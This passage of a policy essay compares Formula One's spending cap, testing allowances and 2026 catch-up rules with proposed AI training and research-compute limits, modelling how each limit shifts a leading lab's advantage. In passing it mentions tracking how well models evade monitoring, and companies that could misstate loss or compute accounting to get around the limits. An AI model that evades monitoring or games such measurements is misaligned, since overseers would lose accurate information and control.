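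Red Bull broke the spending cap in 2021, the cap's first year. The FIA found that the team had overspent by £1.86 million, or 1.6%, but that the excess would have been about 0.4% if Red Bull had claimed a tax credit. In October 2022 it fined Red Bull $7 million and reduced the team's aerodynamic testing by 10% for a year. Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen had won the 2021 championship ten months earlier, and he kept the title. A lab that exceeded a training cap could similarly have a better model in use long before inspectors noticed.

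The penalty had no obvious effect on results. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 and scored 860 points to Mercedes's 409, although Hall had predicted that the penalty would slow the team that year. The FIA had introduced radically new cars in 2022, and Red Bull had understood them best. Under a cap, a team that got its design wrong couldn't simply spend more to replace it.

McLaren then overtook Red Bull without a larger budget. It was fifth in 2022 and near the back early in 2023, but a mid-season redesign of its car made it one of the fastest teams. It won the 2024 constructors' title by 14 points over Ferrari and the 2025 title by 364 over Mercedes. The cap probably helped by preventing Red Bull from outspending it. McLaren also had a new wind tunnel and hired Rob Marshall, a senior Red Bull engineer, who started in January 2024. So a follower can overtake a dominant leader within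 two years when budgets are similar, though McLaren had won eight constructors' titles before and could afford to spend up to the cap. The smaller teams had not caught up after five years of the cap. Only Red Bull, Ferrari, Mercedes and McLaren won races between 2022 and 2025, a pattern that *Benchmarking Formula 1 results using a normal model* (2026) also notes.

### Less testing for the winners

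The FIA also allows more successful teams less aerodynamic testing. Since 2022 the champion has received 70% of a standard allowance, and each lower place adds five percentage points, up to 115% for tenth. The standard allowance is 320 wind-tunnel runs in about two months, so the champion gets 224 and the tenth-placed team 368. The same percentages apply to computer simulations of airflow, which makes the rule the sport's nearest equivalent to a limit on research compute. The FIA updates each team's share in the middle of the year.

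In early 2023 the penalty cut Red Bull's share to 63%, or about 202 runs, while McLaren had 90%, or 288, about 1.4 times as many. If the speed of aerodynamic research rose with roughly the square root of testing, as Parrack assumes for AI compute, McLaren's research would have been about 20% faster. That could add up over a couple of seasons, but it's too small to explain the whole recovery.

The scale also didn't stop McLaren from winning again. As champion, it had the smallest allowance throughout 2025, but it won 14 of the 24 races. It had designed most of that car in 2024, however, when its allowance was larger, so any disadvantage from the smaller allowance would have shown up later. In the first half of 2025, when both teams were designing their 2026 cars, Mercedes had 85% of the standard allowance and McLaren had 70%.

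### The 2026 reset

In 2026 the FIA introduced new cars and new engines together. About half of an engine's power now comes from electricity, according to Sky Sports (2026). To prevent another long period of dominance like the one that began in 2014, the FIA included a catch-up system called Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities, which the FIA's *Power Ups* (2026) explains.

During three periods of the season, the FIA compares the combustion part of each manufacturer's engine with the best one:

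| Power deficit | Extra upgrades | Extra spending outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | None | None |
| 2–4% | One this season, one next | Up to $3 million |
| 4–10% | Two this season, two next | Up to $4.65–8 million, depending on the deficit |
| 10% or more | Two this season, two next | Up to $11 million, plus up to $8 million borrowed from later years in 2026 |

A weak manufacturer gets more money and more chances to improve, but no extra fuel. A similar rule for AI would let a follower do more research without raising its cap on training runs. The amounts are modest, since $11 million is about 6% of an engine maker's annual cap. The measure also leaves out the electrical part, so a manufacturer that is weak mainly in that part might get no help.

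Mercedes won 13 races and both titles in the first season under these rules (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes ends 2026 F1 season with both titles after Abu Dhabi podium*). It had secured the constructors' title in November, 142 points ahead of Ferrari (Wong, 2026, *F1 Team Principals congraulate Mercedes on 2026 Constructors' Championship win*). Mercedes has now come out ahead after two resets, which suggests that experience helps even when every team starts a new design. But McLaren had the same engine and fell from first to fourth, so the engine wasn't the whole reason. Mercedes's larger testing allowance in 2025 may also have helped.

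Red Bull built its own engine for the first time, with help from Ford. Verstappen won five races, and the team beat McLaren to third place by one point after a penalty in the last race, according to Formula Readers' *Verstappen wins in tears in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That is an impressive result for a new engine maker, though Red Bull was already an established team. But Honda was struggling so badly by May that the FIA changed the catch-up rules in a way that would probably help it, according to Autosport's *Honda gets extra F1 power unit help after FIA tweaks rules*. One season is too short to judge whether the catch-up system works, especially since some of the upgrades it grants are for 2027.

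### What statistical studies can separate

Researchers have tried to measure how rule changes affect competitive balance, meaning how evenly matched the competitors are. The longest dataset is in Petróczy and Csató (2026), *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, which covers all 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024. For each race they count the swaps between neighboring cars needed to turn the starting order into the finishing order, then divide by the largest possible number:

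balance = 2 × swaps / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of drivers. With four drivers and three swaps, the balance is 0.5. A balance of zero means every driver finished where they started. By this measure, races have been less balanced in the last two decades than ever before.

Petróczy and Csató also looked for sudden changes in the trend and found them around 1965, 1981 and 1992, but none after the fuel limit or the cost cap. Their main test required at least 11 seasons on each side of a change, so the fuel limit was barely early enough for the test to detect a change there, and the cost cap was too recent. When they allowed shorter periods, they still found no change after 1992, though they had only a few seasons of data under the cost cap. Cars also break down less often than they used to, which keeps the finishing order closer to the starting order even if the gaps between teams haven't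 grown.

A more direct test of the cost cap is Foghsgaard and Nymand's (2024) master's thesis at Copenhagen Business School, *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, which examined all races from 1998 to 2023. It found no evidence that the cap had improved competitive balance within races, within seasons or between seasons. The data include only three seasons under the cap, ending with 2023, when Red Bull won 21 races. McLaren took the title the next year, and adding two more seasons could change the result.

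The effect of the cap is hard to isolate because the FIA changed several rules at once. In 2022 it lowered the cap, froze the engines, made the testing scale steeper and introduced new aerodynamic rules. Petróczy and Csató cite a comparison of 2021 and 2022 in which the slowest drivers got faster and the fastest got slower. Any of these changes could have contributed. Researchers also can't compare capped teams with similar uncapped ones, because the cap applied to every team from the same day.

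The timing of rule changes also makes their effect hard to measure. In *Rule Changes and Competitive Balance in Formula One Motor Racing*, Mastromarco and Runkel found that between 1950 and 2005, rule changes tended to follow unbalanced seasons and that balance then improved. But dominant teams usually decline eventually, so some of the improvement might have happened under the old rules.

### Where the comparison fails

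Formula One has few teams, and only three have won the constructors' title since 2014. A single good designer or bad decision can decide several seasons. Luck could matter just as much in AI, which also has only a handful of leading labs, and this makes the racing record a weaker basis for prediction.

Teams can see much of each other's work. Photographers record every new wing, and rivals can copy its shape within weeks. AI labs can keep their training recipes private, which slows copying. But a follower can distill a released model, whereas a team can't build an engine from a rival engine's lap times. The FIA can also check compliance more easily than an AI inspector could, because it can weigh a car, seal an engine and fit a sensor to the fuel line.

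Every few years the FIA rewrites the technical rules, and much of what the leading team has learned loses its value. The largest changes in the competitive order came after such resets, in 2009, 2014 and 2022. A per-run cap has no scheduled reset. An invention as important as reasoning models could have a similar effect, but nobody can say when one will arrive, and it might come from the incumbent.

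Racing also has fixed seasons and rewards finishing ahead by even a small margin. In AI, customers may not care about a slightly better model, or they may switch to it the same day. A lab can release an improvement whenever it is ready, while a racing team has to wait for the next race and sometimes needs permission.

Finally, an AI model can do research on its successor, whereas a faster car can't help design the next one. In the earlier example with an r of 0.8, this raised the leader's long-run efficiency advantage from 2.7-fold to 150-fold. Mercedes won eight constructors' titles in a row with only a good start and steady work. If automated research works as well as that example assumes, an AI lab with the same start could pull much further ahead.

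## How the form of the limit changes who gains

Governments or AI companies could cap each training run, but they could also limit research, the quality of the finished model, or what its developer may use it for. Each of these limits would leave different parts of an incumbent's lead intact.

Suppose a leading company has 900,000 chips and a follower has 100,000, the same nine-to-one ratio that Parrack estimates between the United States and China. The leader's methods are also four times as efficient as the follower's. If both put the same share of their chips into their largest training run, the leader's model has 36 times the follower's effective compute. The table shows how each limit would change these ratios at first.

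| Limit | Effective compute of newest model, leader ÷ follower | Research compute, leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 9 |
| Fixed cap on each run | 4 | 9 |
| Cap that falls as methods improve | 4 or less | 9 |
| Same share of compute for research | 36 | 9 |
| Same amount of compute for research | 4 | 1 |
| Ceiling on pretraining loss | 1, before post-training | 9 |
| Wait before new models may do research | 36 | 9 |

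### A fixed cap, with and without research

Proposals for a global cap go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft with principles taken from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

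A ban at 10^24 would restrict followers as well as leaders. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much compute, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about five times. A cap of 10^26 would affect far fewer companies. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Such a cap would take little from Anthropic but would remove the advantage of any rival that relied on larger runs.

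A run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $2.2 million, which many followers could afford. But they would need access to a monitored facility, because the agreement prohibits keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would take about eight years to finish such a run.

If the agreement only capped training runs, incumbents would keep all their other advantages, and followers could still copy, distill and do their own research. But the agreement would also restrict research that advances frontier AI. If those restrictions worked perfectly, the leader in the example would stay four times as efficient for as long as its methods remained secret, but its larger fleet and staff could no longer widen that lead. If its methods leaked, it would lose the lead for good, because it couldn't invent new ones. Whether a follower could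 legally adopt a leaked method would depend on what the agreement counted as research.

Scher and colleagues list two drawbacks of their proposal that directly affect incumbents. The proposal would give up the American lead in AI, and inspections could expose sensitive information.

### A cap that falls as methods improve

The draft agreement allows its members to change the thresholds after it takes effect. If they want to hold effective compute constant while efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, they have to lower the cap to

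cap after t years = original cap / g^t

If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years to hold capability constant. A run at the cap would then cost about $80,000, even if chips got no cheaper. Almost any serious follower could afford that, though incumbents would keep their advantages in research.

The regulator also has to decide whose progress to use when lowering the cap. Suppose the leader triples its efficiency in a year while the follower doubles its own. If the regulator divides the cap by three, the leader's next model has the same effective compute as its last one, and the follower's has a third less. If the regulator instead halves the cap because published methods have improved only twofold, the follower's effective compute stays the same and the leader's rises by half. The leader then has a strong reason to keep its methods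 secret. In both cases, the leader's efficiency advantage grows from fourfold to sixfold.

Each reduction in the cap would also shrink any advantage from methods that work best in large runs. Davidson supposes, for example, that a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency fourfold at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. If the gain changed smoothly in between, it would be about 2.4-fold at 10^23. A regulator that didn't account for these shrinking gains would lower the cap too far.

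### A limit on research compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed slowing AI development by moving chips away from research. The paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), describes an example company that uses 64% of its compute to improve its models' capabilities. Under the plan, that share falls to about 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster, so governments should use it to set up something more lasting.

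Their definition of research compute is broad. It includes final training runs, experiments, data generation, and the AI agents that help with any of these. It even includes the compute used to answer customers if the company later trains on those conversations. The limit therefore reduces several incumbent advantages at once, but it reduces the follower's resources in the same proportion. If F is a company's fleet and s is the permitted share,

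(s × F of the leader) / (s × F of the follower) = F of the leader / F of the follower

The share cancels, so the ratio stays the same however strict the limit is. If both companies instead get the same absolute allowance, Q, the ratio is Q/Q = 1, provided that both have enough chips to use all of it.

| Rule | Leader's research chips | Follower's research chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, both use 64% | 576,000 | 64,000 | 9 |
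| At most 20% each | 180,000 | 20,000 | 9 |
| At most 20,000 chips each | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| At most 150,000 chips each | 150,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 |

The share limit still slows the leader, which helps a follower that copies. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, cutting the share from 64% to 20% slows research about 1.8-fold. A leader that used to triple its efficiency every year would improve it about 1.85-fold a year. It would be at most 1.2 times as efficient as a rival that copied everything after four months, compared with 1.4 times before the limit. But a follower that has to make its own discoveries slows down as much as the leader, so it needs 1.8 times as long to make the same progress.

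A share limit also favors companies with many customers. For every chip a company uses for research, it must have four used for other work. An incumbent can rent out those four or use them to serve subscribers. A startup that uses most of its chips for research and has few users would have to pay for extra chips that bring in little money.

An equal allowance would be much harder on incumbents. They would keep their staff, data and existing methods, but they couldn't run more experiments than a follower with a fraction of their chips. If AI did all the research and r were below 1, the efficiency ratio would shrink toward 1. If r were above 1, the company that started with the better model would still widen its lead, because each of its chips would do more research. Formula One goes further and gives the champion the smallest testing allowance.

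A limit could also favor followers by exempting them. An appendix in the website version of the plan, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), discusses how to restrict only the companies at the frontier. If the follower in the table could still use 64% while the leader was held to 20%, the ratio would fall from 9 to 2.8. The follower would presumably lose the exemption once it caught up.

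An August proposal by Lifland and colleagues would leave even less for capabilities research. For example, companies could have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5%. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, to discourage them from using it to improve capabilities. Followers could then read what the leaders learned from that research.

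Tadepalli argues that limits on research compute would be effective because extra experiments explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Such limits would depend heavily on honest accounting. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute use, perhaps every two weeks, and have independent auditors check it. They think extra safeguards could hold the accounting error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

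### A ceiling on loss or capability

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Companies would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example by developing a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

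A ceiling on loss completely removes the leader's advantage in pretraining, which a per-run cap can't do. Once both companies reach the ceiling, their pretrained models are equally good by that measure. A follower can also make up for worse methods by spending more. If reaching the ceiling takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, a leader with an A of 4 needs a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $22 million. A follower with an A of 1 needs four times the compute and pays about $88 million. The leader's efficiency still saves it money and may let it reach the ceiling with a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

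Kaplan replied for Anthropic that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. In one of his examples, reported by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. The limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

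A shift to reinforcement learning would make the incumbents' chips, training tasks and user feedback more valuable, but followers have also done well at it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. Some of the gain at fixed pretraining loss may have come from distilling the leaders' models.

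Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also applies to closed models, which is far from certain. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into post-training if they couldn't improve pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. A loss limit would not stop the first company to do this from using those models to extend its lead.

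A ceiling on the finished model's capability would also cover reinforcement learning. Besides loss, Kaplan recommends tracking overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A fixed ceiling would give followers a stationary target, and catch-up progress has been fast. Once followers reached it, companies would compete on price, speed and reliability, where an incumbent's customers and chips would still help.

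Any such ceiling needs a measure that treats companies alike. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A limit that didn't correct for this would stop Anthropic earlier. Ivanov's study corrects for differences between tokenizers, so this problem looks solvable. Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Kaplan warns that a company could make its measured loss look worse without weakening its model. Larsen and colleagues give the same warning and want competent outside auditors to check.

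### A wait before new models do research

Under a waiting period, a company could train and sell a new model but would have to wait before using it to build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months.

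The effect depends on how much of the research AI does. Suppose it does all of it, r is 1, and neither company uses the other's models or methods. A company's research input is then its fleet times the efficiency of its models from w years ago, and its growth rate settles at

g = g₀ × e^(−λgw)

Here g₀ is the growth rate without a wait, and λ is again 0.51. The table is for a leader with 3.5 times the follower's compute.

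| Required wait | Leader's yearly efficiency gain | Follower's yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 14 days | 2.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 9 months | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |

A two-week wait makes almost no difference, but a nine-month wait slows both companies. It slows the leader more, because a company that improves faster loses more by using old models. The leader's lead still grows, since it keeps its larger fleet. If people did most of the research, even the longer wait would have little effect.

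Followers could gain more if they had access to the leader's models. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waits that apply only inside the company from those that also apply to outside users. If only the leader had to wait, and it still served rivals, a follower could rent the leader's newest model on the day of release and briefly have a better research assistant than the leader's own staff. If everyone had to wait nine months, the follower could start using a released model for research on the same day as the leader. The leader would lose the head start it gets from its in-house models, and its remaining advantage in AI research labor would be having more chips to run them on.

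elifland and romeo consider a share limit about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The limit would slow research immediately, and the wait would help more over the long run. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland argues that even a waiting period requires verified records of compute use, because auditors need to know which models a company's chips are running.

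### Two years of unused gains

Some limits, such as a ceiling on loss, let a company discover better methods but forbid it to build the better models those methods make possible. This creates an algorithmic overhang, a stock of efficiency gains that the company could use as soon as the limit ended. A fixed per-run cap creates little overhang, because developers can put most new methods into their next permitted run.

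Suppose a leader and a follower both reach a loss ceiling with runs of 10^25 FLOP. Over the next two years, the leader triples its training efficiency each year and the follower doubles its own. Neither may train a model with a lower loss, so their pretrained models remain equally good. The better methods only reduce the compute needed to reach the ceiling, to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the leader and 2.5 × 10^24 for the follower by the end of the two years. Then the limit ends, and both go back to runs of 10^25 FLOP.

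| | Effective compute under the ceiling | Efficiency gain after two years | Effective compute after the ceiling ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^25 | 9-fold | 9 × 10^25 |
| Follower | 10^25 | 4-fold | 4 × 10^25 |
| Follower with the leader's methods | 10^25 | 9-fold | 9 × 10^25 |

On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues' study, the leader's first new model would be about 0.37 units better than its last one, a slightly larger step than from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The follower would gain about 0.23 units. Customers would get two years of progress in the few months it takes to train a model, and they would see the leader's advantage for the first time. The actual jump could be smaller, because the leader couldn't have tested its methods beyond the ceiling, and some might fail there.

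Larsen and colleagues warn that other companies could steal unused methods or learn them through leaks. In the example, a follower that did so would catch up with the leader as soon as the limit ended. Distillation wouldn't give the follower the same benefit, because the leader would have no better model to distill. They also warn that a company could progress very fast if the limit were relaxed or the company chose to break it, and might return to roughly the path it would have followed without a limit.

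Most other ways of slowing AI create an overhang. If a company limited to using 20% of its compute for research could go back to 64%, its research compute would immediately more than triple. At the end of a waiting period, a company could immediately use its newest models for research. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too, so that companies accumulate fewer unused gains. That would stop the leader from building a hidden lead, but also stop the follower from catching up through its own discoveries.

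They still think a loss limit would be worthwhile without that addition. An overhang makes a delay harmful overall only if the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good. The limit might also last indefinitely, or governments might relax it gradually. In the example, if governments first allowed three times the old effective compute, both companies could reach the new ceiling immediately. The leader's advantage would appear only when the ceiling rose beyond the follower's reach, and by then the follower would have had more time to improve.
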